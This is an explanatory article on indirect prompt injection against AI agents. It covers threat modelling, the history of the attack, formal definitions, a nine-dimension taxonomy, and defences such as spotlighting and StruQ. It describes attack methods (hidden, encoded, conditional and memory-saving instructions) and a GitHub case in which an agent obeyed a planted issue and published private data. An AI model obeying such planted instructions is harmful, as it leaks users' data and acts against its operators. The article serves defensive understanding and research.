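# Indirect prompt injection and the AI threats that traditional security frameworks miss

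## How AI agents work and what a threat model is

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions over several steps, such as searching files, sending mail or moving money. Agents are useful because they accept requests in ordinary language and don't need a programmer to specify the steps for each one. They also create a security problem, because much of the text they act on comes from strangers, who may be able to steer an agent by choosing their words well. This attack is called indirect prompt injection.

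Security engineers use threat modelling to find weaknesses in a system before attackers do. The result, a threat model, is a structured account of what needs protection, from whom, by which routes harm can come, and what the builders do about each route. The method was developed around ordinary software such as databases and web servers. How well it works for agents depends on the details of how agents and threat modelling each work.

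### One request, from message to payment

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI agent as an office assistant. The agent reads email from anyone, searches company files, remembers preferences, sends email and pays invoices. An employee asks it to check whether the printer supplier has sent its September invoice and to pay it if the amount matches the contract.

The assistant is built around a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how it is likely to continue. The model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word with its own number. The model itself has no connection to the mailbox or the bank, and no memory of earlier sessions. Everything it works from has to be in the context window, which is all the text it receives at one time, from every source, as a single sequence of tokens. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* gives a limit of one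 million tokens for most of its current Claude models, and a single request can include up to 600 images or PDF pages.

Before the model runs, ordinary software assembles the window. The operator's instructions, written by the company's IT department, go at the top. They set out the assistant's purpose and tone and forbid payments without a contract. Descriptions of the available tools come next. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that these go into the system message (the block of standing instructions) and count as input like any other text. Notes saved in earlier sessions follow, such as a note that this employee likes short answers and wants receipts copied to her manager. Her message comes last.

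A user sees a conversation as separate messages. Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens*, part of a course on agents, explains that the interface creates this separation and that software joins all the messages into one prompt before the model processes them. Special tokens, which are entries in the same list of numbers as the words, mark where each message begins and who is speaking. OpenAI documents one such format, called harmony, which it used to train its openly downloadable gpt-oss models. Token number 200006 opens a message, a header with the speaker's role follows, and token number 200007 closes it. If instructions conflict, the model is supposed to prioritize them by role in the order system, developer, user, assistant and tool output.

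The model then outputs more text. For the employee's request, this text is a tool call, a request for the surrounding software to carry out an action, here searching the mailbox for the supplier's name. Before the search can happen, the software has to extract the call from the output and check it. As Aalto University's *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation* stresses, the software also has to decide whether the call should run at all. In OpenAI's system, developers can turn on a strict mode that makes every call fit a predefined form, so that an amount is always a number and no required field is missing, but this doesn't ensure that the amount is correct.

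The search finds an email from the supplier with the invoice attached. The software appends the text of both to the window and runs the model again on the whole sequence. The model now outputs a call to search the company's files for the contract, and the software adds the contract to the window. On the third run, the model outputs a payment call with an amount and an account number. The software makes the payment and appends a confirmation. On the fourth run, the model outputs no tool call, only a sentence telling the employee that the invoice is paid, and the task ends. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

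By that fourth run, the context window contains text from several sources. The IT department wrote the instructions, the employee wrote her request, a colleague wrote the contract, and the supplier wrote the invoice. The model produced the saved notes and the earlier tool calls. The money went to the account number in the supplier's email.

Fetching outside text into the window is called retrieval, and it comes in two forms. In the older form, software selects relevant passages before the model runs, usually by comparing numerical representations of the question and of each document. In the newer form, which Anthropic says is becoming more common, the agent starts with references such as file paths and web links and loads their contents through tool calls as it works. The office assistant works in the second way. Each result shapes its next search, so its operator cannot list in advance which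 documents a request will bring into the window.

An agent's memory is also text that software stores and puts back into a later context window. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, keeps a file of notes from previous sessions. When a new session begins, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that file, whichever comes first. Long tasks use a related technique called compaction. As the window fills up, the model summarizes the work so far, and the software opens a new window with the summary in place of most of the original text.

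### Why the same request can end differently

If the employee sent the same request twice, with the same mail and the same files, the assistant might take different steps the second time. For each token, the model calculates a probability for every candidate, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw early on changes the text that the model uses to calculate the probabilities for all later tokens.

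Developers can turn off random selection by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token. Outputs still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports a test in which an open model was given the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

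The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

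This is more an engineering choice than an inevitability. When Thinking Machines replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that ignore batch size, all 1,000 answers came out identical. But in a separate test with a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds on the standard software took 42 on the faster of two repeatable versions. This kind of repeatability also applies only to identical inputs. If one word in the supplier's mail changes, the earlier runs no longer guarantee what the model will produce.

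### Threat modelling for ordinary software

A web shop is a familiar example. Shoppers use their own browsers, a web application takes their orders, a database stores them, and an outside payment provider charges their cards.

Threat modeling begins with assets, the things of value that need protection. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* includes intangible assets such as customer trust and availability alongside money, passwords and card data. The shop's assets would include card details, home addresses, correct prices and the ability to keep selling in December. The next step is to identify adversaries, such as a thief with stolen passwords, a shopper who wants to pay almost nothing for a camera, a rival, or an employee with access to the database. Microsoft advises teams to record who carries out each threat, what conditions must hold beforehand, what that person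 does, and the consequences for assets and users.

To find the routes, engineers draw a data-flow diagram. *Threat Modeling*, an article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues on the practice at Microsoft, uses circles for processes (running programs), parallel lines for data stores, arrows for data flows, and rectangles for "interactors", the people and outside services at the edges of the system. Dotted lines mark trust boundaries, where data passes between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. The article's worked example is a system that collects sales files from the laptops of a sales force. The first draft of the diagram showed data going into a database but nobody reading it, because the customer had not mentioned reading. The article treats this as a mistake, since who reads the database matters for security. It also redraws the laptops as interactors outside the system,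 because an attacker may not use the company's software or follow its protocol.

The web shop has the same boundary between the browser and the web application. The shop's page may show a price of 900 euros, but the shopper controls the browser and can send back an order with any price. Microsoft's guide says that calls across a boundary often need authentication (checking who the caller is) and authorisation (checking whether the caller is allowed to do this), and that the system may have to validate or block the data.

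Once the diagram is complete, the team checks it for threats, usually with STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types. Each type violates a property that a secure system should have. Wikipedia's *STRIDE (security)* credits STRIDE to Praerit Garg and Loren Kohnfelder at Microsoft.

| Threat type | Property it violates | Example in a web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A thief logs in with a customer's stolen password. |
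| Tampering | Integrity | A shopper alters the price in the order that her browser sends. |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A buyer denies having placed an order, and the shop has no record to settle the matter. |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | One customer can open another customer's order and read the home address. |
| Denial of service | Availability | A rival floods the checkout with requests on the busiest day of the year. |
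| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An ordinary customer account gains access to the staff page for refunds. |

Repudiation is the least intuitive of the six. Rose-Hulman's *STRIDE*, a one-page summary drawn from a textbook by the security engineer Adam Shostack, notes that a denial can be honest or false. The buyer may really not have placed the order, and the designer's concern is the evidence the system keeps.

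Applying the checklist is almost mechanical. Hernan and colleagues treat data flows and data stores as open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, processes as open to all six types of threat, and interactors as open to spoofing and repudiation. The shop has one process, one store, two interactors and, counting each direction separately, six data flows, which makes 31 questions to answer. Shostack, who helped Microsoft's product teams with their threat models, reported that the company used to ask developers to brainstorm and found that some structure worked much better.

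Microsoft's publications differ in tone on how much STRIDE achieves by itself. According to *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012), once a team knows the elements of its system, STRIDE determines the list of potential threats automatically. The company's later guide recommends STRIDE for novices who might otherwise miss whole categories of threat, but warns that the checklist can miss important design flaws and is no substitute for thinking like an attacker. Hernan and colleagues add that even a team that has dealt with every threat to every component cannot prove the whole system secure, because threats frequently appear only when someone joins systems together and breaks an assumption that one of them relied on. It is therefore fairer to judge threat modelling by the whole practice, including the attacker's viewpoint, than by STRIDE's six categories alone.

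After listing the threats, the team chooses countermeasures. Many apply the principle of least privilege, which Hernan and colleagues, summarising Saltzer and Schroeder's classic design principles, state as "No more privileges than what is needed." The part of the shop that displays products needs to read the price list but not change it. If the developers don't give that part write permission, an intruder who takes it over still cannot change the prices. Microsoft also tells designers to assume that attackers will get past any single control, and so to put several layers of controls between attackers and the assets. The team repeats the cycle until it can accept the remaining threats, which make up the residual risk.

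### What the practice takes for granted

Microsoft asks teams to challenge their security assumptions, such as the belief that all authenticated users have benign intent. The method's own steps also include assumptions, which are rarely stated in the guides.

A diagram with a circle for each process relies on the code paths being known. Developers wrote the web application, so a reviewer can follow an order from the form to the database and see what the program does with it at every stage, including when something goes wrong.

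Validation at the boundary assumes that inputs are typed, meaning that each has a format the program can check. A quantity must be a whole number, a postcode must fit a pattern, and the shop rejects anything that does not. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), which extended Microsoft's practice to machine learning, has reviewers question this assumption by asking whether the team has defined a well-formed input for its model and what happens to inputs that do not meet the definition.

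Testing relies on repeatable behaviour. Microsoft wants teams to check that each countermeasure works as intended, using automated tests where possible. If the shop rejects an altered price in a test, engineers assume the same code will reject that price next month.

Teams also record every threat as a work item with a severity rating and track the fix in the same system as their other engineering tasks. This process depends on developers being able to patch the flaw. For example, if the shop's code trusted the price sent by the browser, a developer changes it to look up the price in the shop's own database, reruns the tests and closes the item.

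## What indirect prompt injection is

Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which instructions placed in content an agent reads make the agent act against the wishes of its user or operator. Suppose a stranger emails the office assistant an invoice containing a line that tells it to forward the employee's other invoices to an outside address. The attack succeeds if the assistant forwards them. The stranger only had to send an email to an agent that reads mail from anyone and has permission to send mail, so she didn't need to log in to anything or exploit a bug in the mail software.

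### Where the idea came from

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. If a careless web developer builds a query by joining fixed SQL to whatever a visitor types into a form, a visitor can type SQL instead of a name and add commands, such as one that deletes a table. The standard remedy is a parameterized query, in which the developer passes the command and the visitor's text separately and the database never runs the text as a command. With this remedy, developers only have to patch the flaw once.

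In 2022, programs built on language models joined text in much the same way. The AI security company Preamble found the flaw while using GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to classify text. It reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour, but there was no quick fix. Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* says the flaw still existed months later when other researchers found it and it went viral on Twitter. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, gives the same order of events and credits Riley Goodside with the first public demonstration in September 2022.

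Goodside's prompt asked GPT-3 to translate a passage into French. The passage was an English instruction to disregard the request and output a taunt, and the model did. It did the same when Goodside added a warning that the passage might contain tricks. The next day, 12 September, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Willison (2025) credits an earlier use to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who wrote of "a prompt-injection attack" on 13 May 2022, ten days after Preamble's report. Willison hoped that models would one day accept instructions and data as separate parameters, as databases do. In April 2023 he added to his post that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture.

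In Goodside's example, the program's user typed the hostile text. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for cases where someone else writes it. They found that instructions on a web page, invisible to a human reader, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page the user had open. They also demonstrated attacks on code-completion tools and on test applications they had built on GPT-4. These demonstrations were qualitative, so they show that the attack was possible but not how often it would work.

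Greshake and colleagues described several ways to deliver an injection. An attacker can leave text where an agent is likely to find it, such as a website or a public code repository, or send it directly by email. She can hide it in an image, or use a short first instruction to make the model fetch a longer one. She can also trick users into pasting her text into a chat. The software then records the text as the user's message, although the user didn't write it and may not have read it, so it makes more sense to classify the attack by who wrote the instruction than by the channel it came through.

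### Attacks that look similar

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer service agent instructed never to reveal how the company calculates prices. A logged-in customer tells it to ignore those instructions and explain the pricing. The operator is the victim, but it knows which account the attack came from. In indirect prompt injection, the user is usually a victim too, and the attacker may not have an account.

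Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past a model's safety training. In Siu and colleagues' example, a researcher asks a biology agent how to make a weapon from anthrax, which the model should refuse to explain to anybody. The pricing request is different because an internal auditor could properly make it. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. His definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, reserve "prompt injection" for attacks on applications that join trusted and untrusted text. Usage hasn't settled, and OWASP's and MITRE's widely used catalogues of AI threats both treat jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection, according to *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, a blog post by the security vendor Pillar Security.

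Forwarding an invoice is an ordinary office task, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not teach it to refuse this one. The request is harmful only because of who made it and where the invoice goes.

In training-data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data a developer uses to train a model, which changes how the finished model behaves for everyone who uses it. Indirect prompt injection happens later and works entirely through the context window, without changing the model. Greshake and colleagues point out that it takes less skill and money than planting a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) in a language model, and requires almost no control over the model.

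Ordinary false information is the hardest of these to separate from injection. In the printer invoice example, the assistant paid the account listed in the supplier's email. A thief could send a convincing fake invoice with her own account number, and the assistant might pay her even though the invoice contained no instructions. That is fraud, and it also works on human clerks. If the invoice also told the assistant to skip the contract check, it would be an injection. A line such as "our bank details have changed" is somewhere in between, because it is worded as a statement but has the effect of a request.

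Siu and colleagues count any input that caused the action as an instruction. By that test, the false account number might be an instruction too. They acknowledge that the test gives a yes-or-no answer even though influence is a matter of degree, and that the same words can be an instruction in one context and not in another. In practice, a threat model should list both injected instructions and false data, because a filter that catches instructions won't catch a false account number.

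### One sentence, two meanings

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder case for any definition. A document contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user asks for a summary of the document, the agent should treat the sentence as text to summarize and not send anything, but if the user asks the agent to do what the document says, it should follow the sentence as an instruction.

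The definition covers both requests because it depends on what the user and operator want. Sending the report goes against the user's wishes if they asked for a summary, and fulfils them if they asked the agent to follow the instructions. In a third case, a colleague wrote the sentence in good faith for human readers, but the agent sends the report even though it was asked only for a summary. This is a malfunction rather than an injection, because nobody attacked the agent.

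Whether a text is an injection therefore depends on its context. A program that scans for hostile instructions but sees only the document cannot classify Chang and colleagues' sentence correctly in both situations, because it must either block the sentence and break the second request or allow it and leave the first exposed. The sender can matter as much as the request. In another of Chang and colleagues' examples, an email asking for details of a company's stock market launch may be routine from a coworker and an attack from anyone else.

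A user who asks an agent to follow a document doesn't necessarily want it to carry out every instruction inside. In one attack that Chang and colleagues examine, the user asked Anthropic's Claude to follow a PDF of setup instructions. The PDF contained an encoded destructive command among genuine-looking steps, and the user obviously didn't want Claude to run it. People rarely spell out such limits, so an agent has to infer them from the task and the operator's rules.

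### A formal definition

Siu and colleagues express the same idea as a test of each action the agent takes. The test needs three pieces of information about an action *a*:

- which inputs acted as instructions for *a*;
- where those inputs came from, and whether each source belongs to the set *A* of authenticated sources, which includes logged-in users and system processes but not outside web pages or files;
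- whether *a* serves the objective *o* that the user set, given the record *T* of the agent's steps so far. A function *H* gives 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

In slightly simplified notation, an indirect prompt injection has occurred if at least one source *s* of the instructions meets both of these conditions:

*s* ∉ *A* and *H*(*a*, *T*, *o*) = 0

A recipe website that says to bake at 350°F is an unauthenticated source, but baking serves the user's wish to cook, so *H* is 1 and there is no injection. If the user asks for a summary of customer emails and one of them gets the agent to send out all the customer data, *H* is 0 and there is an injection. Chang and colleagues' sentence also fits the formula. Its text and source are the same in both requests, but *o* changes, which changes *H*.

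*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gave an earlier formal definition that didn't include the source. It defined a prompt injection attack as one that modifies the data so that the application accomplishes an injected task "instead of the target task". Read literally, this excludes attacks in which the agent completes both the user's task and the injected one. Siu and colleagues' definition rightly includes them.

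The paper's framework conflicts with one of its own examples. A user asks an agent to order ingredients, and text in the recipe tells it which of the user's payment methods to use. The paper calls this a violation because only the user should choose the payment method. But it also says that the purchase serves the user's task, which makes *H* equal to 1. With that value, the formula above doesn't count the case as an injection, and the rule on sources in the paper's overall definition of security allows it too.

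An invoice that lists a thief's account number raises the same difficulty. If *H* only measures whether paying an invoice serves the employee's request, the payment passes. If *H* also depends on who receives the money, computing it requires the supplier's real account number, which is not in the request.

The formula also excludes some sources. Siu and colleagues count their cooking agent's pantry database as authenticated, so an instruction planted there would not be an indirect prompt injection under their definition. The resulting action would still count as a violation under the framework because it doesn't serve the task.

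Nobody can yet compute these functions exactly. Siu and colleagues present them as ideals that specify what information a defence would need, and they say that tracing an action back to the inputs that caused it is an open research problem. The definition is therefore more useful for deciding what counts as an injection than for detecting one as it happens.

### Nine ways in which injections differ

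Two attacks can both be indirect prompt injections and still require different defences. Chang and colleagues describe nine dimensions along which injections vary, each with two categories. They included a dimension only if switching categories changes what a defence has to observe, where it has to act or what it has to assume.

Three of the dimensions depend mainly on the attacker's text:

- **Fragmentation.** An invoice may contain the whole attack, or half of it plus a reference to another page with the rest. Each half can look harmless alone, so a defence has to remember earlier inputs and consider them together.
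- **Instruction interpretability.** The instruction may be in plain English, or in an encoding or foreign language that a reviewer can't read. The agent's model may understand it anyway. A detector has to understand at least as much as the model does, or treat unreadable text as suspicious.
- **Conditionality.** One instruction tells the agent to forward the invoice. Another tells it to do so only if the user asks to pay. Some defences run the agent on a test task and look for odd behaviour, and they will miss the second instruction unless the test happens to meet its condition.

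Three more depend on the system that the agent is part of:

- **Source label.** The invoice may come from an outside sender whom the company's policy treats as untrusted, or from a colleague whom it trusts. A defence needs a reliable record of where each text came from. It also has to allow for a dishonest colleague or a stolen account.
- **Presentation visibility.** The instruction may be on the page or in file metadata that the normal view doesn't show. Human review only helps if the reviewer can see everything that the model receives.
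- **Agent state modification.** The instruction may ask for one invoice, or tell the agent to save a rule to forward every invoice in future. Deleting the original invoice doesn't delete a saved rule, so a defence has to monitor what the agent writes to memory and how it uses those notes later.

For the remaining three, a defence has to know what the user asked for:

- **Topic relation.** An instruction to replace the summary with an advertisement for some unrelated product is off-topic. An instruction to report a lower total is on-topic. Limiting the agent to actions that fit the task can block some off-topic attacks. It can't stop the false total, where the defence has to distinguish a planted instruction from what the invoice genuinely says.
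- **Intended effect.** The attacker may want an extra action, such as paying an invoice that the user only wanted summarized. Or she may want to change only the content, so that the summary gives $50 instead of $500. A list of the tools that the agent used would reveal the extra payment. To find the wrong figure, a defence has to check the details of each tool call and the final answer.
- **Original-task completion.** The agent may send a receipt to the attacker instead of the employee's manager, or to both of them. If the manager gets her copy, nothing seems to be missing. A defence has to examine everything the agent did as well as whether it finished the job.

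The categories describe what the attacker intends, so they stay the same even if the agent ignores the instruction. They can also combine in ways that are hard to detect. For example, if an attacker gets her address added to the recipients of an email the employee asked for, the agent still uses the expected tool and completes the employee's task. Checks on tool names and task completion would both miss the attack.

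The nine dimensions give 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations, and existing benchmarks leave many pairings of categories untested. Some evidence suggests that these gaps matter in practice. Chang and colleagues took 40 attacks from AgentDojo, a standard test set, that had all failed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. They used another model to rewrite each one as a conditional, on-topic attack that changed only content, and seven of the 40 new versions succeeded. The sample is small, and the success rate could only rise because all the original attacks had failed, but the result shows that resistance to one type of injection doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

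### The GitHub case

A demonstration from May 2025 shows how these distinctions apply to a working product. Programmers use the website GitHub to store code in public or private repositories. Anyone can report a problem with a public repository by filing an "issue". GitHub provides software that lets AI agents use the site through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools.

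Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how the company's researchers set up an account with one public repository and several private ones. The issue they filed on the public one contained instructions whose purpose was disguised. Acting as the owner, they then asked an agent running Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, collected information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed change to a repository) on the public one, where anyone could read it. The information included the name of a private project, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

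This demonstration used prepared data and doesn't show how often the attack would have worked. Claude Desktop, the agent's application, asks users by default to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs says many users choose to allow all calls and stop checking them.

Every action the agent took was within its permissions. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes that the agent could see private information because it used the user's own account, and that the attack didn't rely on a bug in the server. Invariant Labs calls its finding a critical vulnerability in the integration, but agrees that the server's code is not at fault and that GitHub couldn't fix the problem by changing the server alone. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison attributes the danger to combining access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out.

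Chang and colleagues classify the case as follows.

| Dimension | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted | Anyone on GitHub could file an issue. |
| Fragmentation | Single payload | One issue contained the whole attack. |
| Presentation visibility | Visible | The instructions were in the text of the issue. |
| Instruction interpretability | Directly interpretable | A reader could understand them without decoding anything. |
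| Conditionality | Unconditional | They set no condition for the agent to act. |
| Agent state modification | Not modifying | They didn't ask the agent to save anything for later tasks. |
| Topic relation | On-topic | They looked like part of the requested work on issues. |
| Intended effect | Tool selection | They added steps, including reading private repositories. |
| Original-task completion | Preserving | They didn't tell the agent to abandon the user's request. |

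The on-topic label is debatable. Chang and colleagues justify it by saying that the malicious actions came through the same GitHub workflow the user had authorised. But their rules for automated labelling require an on-topic attack to affect the result the user wanted, and sharing a platform or tool is not enough.

The category of an injection may depend on what the user asked for. In Chang and colleagues' account, the user asks the agent to inspect and address the issue, so a pull request that claims to resolve it is arguably part of the expected result. In Invariant Labs' account, the user only asks the agent to "have a look" at the open issues, so publishing anything seems well outside the task.

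The case is an injection by Siu and colleagues' definition under either request, as long as *H* reflects what the pull request contained. The instructions came from an unauthenticated stranger, and revealing the owner's salary doesn't help resolve an issue. Someone who checked only whether opening a pull request was a reasonable way to address an issue could still have missed the injection.

Invariant Labs recommends limiting the agent to one repository per session. Software can enforce this rule by comparing the repository names in successive tool calls, without interpreting the issue or guessing what the user wanted. The company sells a product that applies such rules, so it has an interest in recommending them, but this one would have blocked the leak in its demonstration. It would also block an owner who had a good reason to work on two repositories at once.

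## Whether a language model can separate data from instructions

Developers can cure SQL injection completely, but nobody yet has a complete cure for indirect prompt injection. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an argument that this difference may be permanent. The article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, reasons in three steps:

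1. SQL injection has a cure because databases process commands and data differently, so a parameterized query can keep them apart whatever the data contains.
2. A language model makes no such distinction. It only predicts the next token from the text so far.
3. Developers may therefore never be able to mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection.

In the same article, David C calls it "very possible" that no total mitigation will ever exist, but also writes that the risk "can't be mitigated". The first claim is more cautious and much easier to defend.

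### How a database keeps them apart

Suppose the company with the office assistant also has a web page where staff type in a supplier's name to look up its invoices. The program pastes the name straight into a query:

`SELECT total FROM invoices WHERE supplier = 'Miller Print'`

This asks for the total of every invoice from Miller Print. The quotation marks show the database where the name begins and ends. Then someone looks up O'Brien Print:

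`SELECT total FROM invoices WHERE supplier = 'O'Brien Print'`

The database reads the apostrophe as the end of the name, so it takes the supplier to be "O", tries to interpret the rest as SQL, and reports an error. One character of data has accidentally changed the structure of the command. An attacker would add the apostrophe deliberately and put working SQL after it.

In the parameterized version, a placeholder stands where the name would go:

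`SELECT total FROM invoices WHERE supplier = ?`

The database works out the structure of this query before it receives the supplier's name. It will search the invoices table, compare the supplier column with one value, and return the totals. The program supplies the name separately, and the database only compares it with the names in the table. The name O'Brien Print now works despite its apostrophe. If someone enters an entire SQL command, the database looks for a supplier with that name and finds none.

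This guarantee covers every possible input, including attacks nobody has thought of, but it doesn't ensure that the data is correct. A parameterized query will store a thief's account number just as it would the supplier's. It also protects only the websites that use it. According to David C, SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when few of the websites that relied on SQL had dealt with the risk.

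*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces the same flaw back to payphones. The phone network signalled that a caller had hung up by sending a 2600 Hz tone over the same line as the voice. A hacker known as Captain Crunch found that a toy whistle from a cereal box produced this tone and let him call for free. The phone companies eventually moved such signals to a separate channel, so callers could no longer imitate them with sound.

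### Why a prompt has no equivalent step

A developer could write a similar template for the office assistant, such as "Report the total on this invoice: ?", and supply the invoice separately. But both end up in the same context window, and the model calculates its answer from all of it. Even if the software processes the instruction first and stores the result to save time, each token of the answer still depends on both the instruction and the invoice, so the instruction never becomes a fixed procedure that the invoice can only fill in.

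The model also has to do more with the invoice than a database does with a name. It has to work out which figure is the total and whether a discount applies, and it does this with the same learned abilities it uses to understand instructions. An agent's next action should often depend on what it has read, as in the printer example, where the account number in the payment call came from the supplier's email.

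David C's second step is still too strong as a description of current models. OpenAI's harmony format, for example, marks who wrote each message, so the model does receive information about sources. But a model may not always act on a reliable label, as a database does with a parameterized query. Ordinary software can supply the label because it tracks which text came from the mailbox, but the model has to learn how to use it. *LTBD* (2026), which proposes trainable boundary markers, also warns that separating the text structurally doesn't ensure that a model will respect the boundary.

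### Measuring separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, turned the question into a number. They treat a model as a function *g*(*s*, *d*) of an instruction *s* and some data *d*. They then take a short extra request *x*, called a probe, and compare what happens when they add it to the data with what happens when they add it to the instruction:

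separation = average of *D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) )

*D* measures how much the two distributions of outputs differ. A model that separates well carries out the probe when it is in the instruction but not when it is in the data, so the difference is large. If the software joins the instruction and the data without marking either, both arrangements produce the same string, *s* + *x* + *d*, and the score is zero. No training could help then, because the information about who wrote *x* is lost before the model runs.

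This formula is impractical to compute, so the researchers used probes whose answers are easy to recognize in the output. In one test, the instruction asks for the sentiment of a passage about a failed product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has almost certainly answered the probe. The practical score is the share of probes that a model leaves unanswered when they appear in the data, counting only those it answers when they appear in the instructions.

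On 9,160 such tests, nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2% without any special measures. GPT-4 scored 20.8%. It answered about 7,600 probes when they appeared in its instructions, and it also answered about 6,000 of those when they appeared in the data. Larger or newer models often scored lower than smaller or older models in the same family, perhaps because they are better at doing two tasks at once.

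Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, raised the average separation score of the seven openly available models from 37.5% to 95.5%. It also made them less useful, as they answered only 50.0% of the probes they were supposed to answer, down from 67.8%. A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's score to 95.3% without this loss. But GPT-4 had helped write the test, which may have given it an advantage, and it still answered hundreds of probes that it should not have answered.

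These scores are also somewhat unfair to the models, because the data was in the user's message and developers train models to do what users ask. But the probes were undisguised, and nobody was trying to make them work. The scores show how often a model confuses data with instructions by accident, and give little evidence of how well it would resist a deliberate attack.

### Marking untrusted text

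The simplest defence is to make the boundary between data and instructions more obvious. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) describe three ways to do this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the untrusted text. Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so an invoice might read "Total^due^900^euros". Encoding converts the whole text into a format such as base64, which looks like gibberish to people but is readable to capable models. In each case, the system message explains the marking and tells the model not to obey any instructions in the marked text.

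The researchers tested these methods on 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to drop the task and output a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo had to summarize the documents, the attack worked about half the time. Delimiters roughly halved that rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to 0.0%. When the model had to answer questions about the documents, the attack worked 8.0% of the time with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. Encoding also made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, so the researchers recommend it only for stronger models.

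The main test counted an attack as successful only if it completely displaced the user's task. An agent that wrote the summary and also obeyed the attacker might have passed, which is a serious omission for agents that send mail. Hines and colleagues report similar trends under a looser definition of success.

They also suggest choosing a new random marker for each request. With five symbols drawn from a set of 30, an attacker would have a 1 in 24.3 million (30⁵) chance of guessing it. This makes the boundary very hard to forge, but the model might follow a persuasive instruction even when the markers around it are intact.

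Nobody is sure why spotlighting works. Hines and colleagues suspect that it moves untrusted tokens into a different region of the model's internal representations. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) examines a version that inserts a marker every eight characters, and attributes its effect mainly to breaking up the tokens of typical attack phrases. If that fully explains the effect, the model hasn't learned to separate data from instructions, and an attacker could look for phrases that still work when broken up.

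Spotlighting therefore reduces the rate of successful attacks but doesn't guarantee protection, and Hines and colleagues don't claim that it does. They compare it to an early fix in telephony, which put control signals on the same line as the voice but at a different frequency. This kept ordinary conversation from triggering the controls by accident, but people could still trigger them deliberately with a whistle at the right frequency.

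### Training models to rank their sources

A more thorough approach is to train the model to treat text differently depending on its source. In StruQ, a system by Chen and colleagues, the program supplies the instruction and the data separately, much as in a parameterized query. A front end joins them with reserved tokens and removes anything in the data that could imitate those tokens. The researchers then train the model on examples with extra instructions in the data and reward answers that ignore them. The front end is ordinary software and can reliably prevent forged tokens, but whether the model ignores the extra instructions still depends on training.

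Chen and colleagues tested StruQ against handwritten attacks, and it cut the success rate of each to below 2%. It did less well against GCG, an automated method that uses a model's internal calculations to search for effective strings of tokens. On a Llama model, GCG's success rate fell from 97% to 58%. The researchers say the system is "not yet fully secure".

*SecAlign* (2024) trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that follows the user over the one that follows the injection. Optimized attacks succeeded less than a quarter as often against it as against StruQ. But the evidence for both defences was rather thin. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out that the published success rates relied mainly on one injected instruction, to print a fixed phrase. Its own tests with more varied tasks gave markedly different results for the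 GCG attack.

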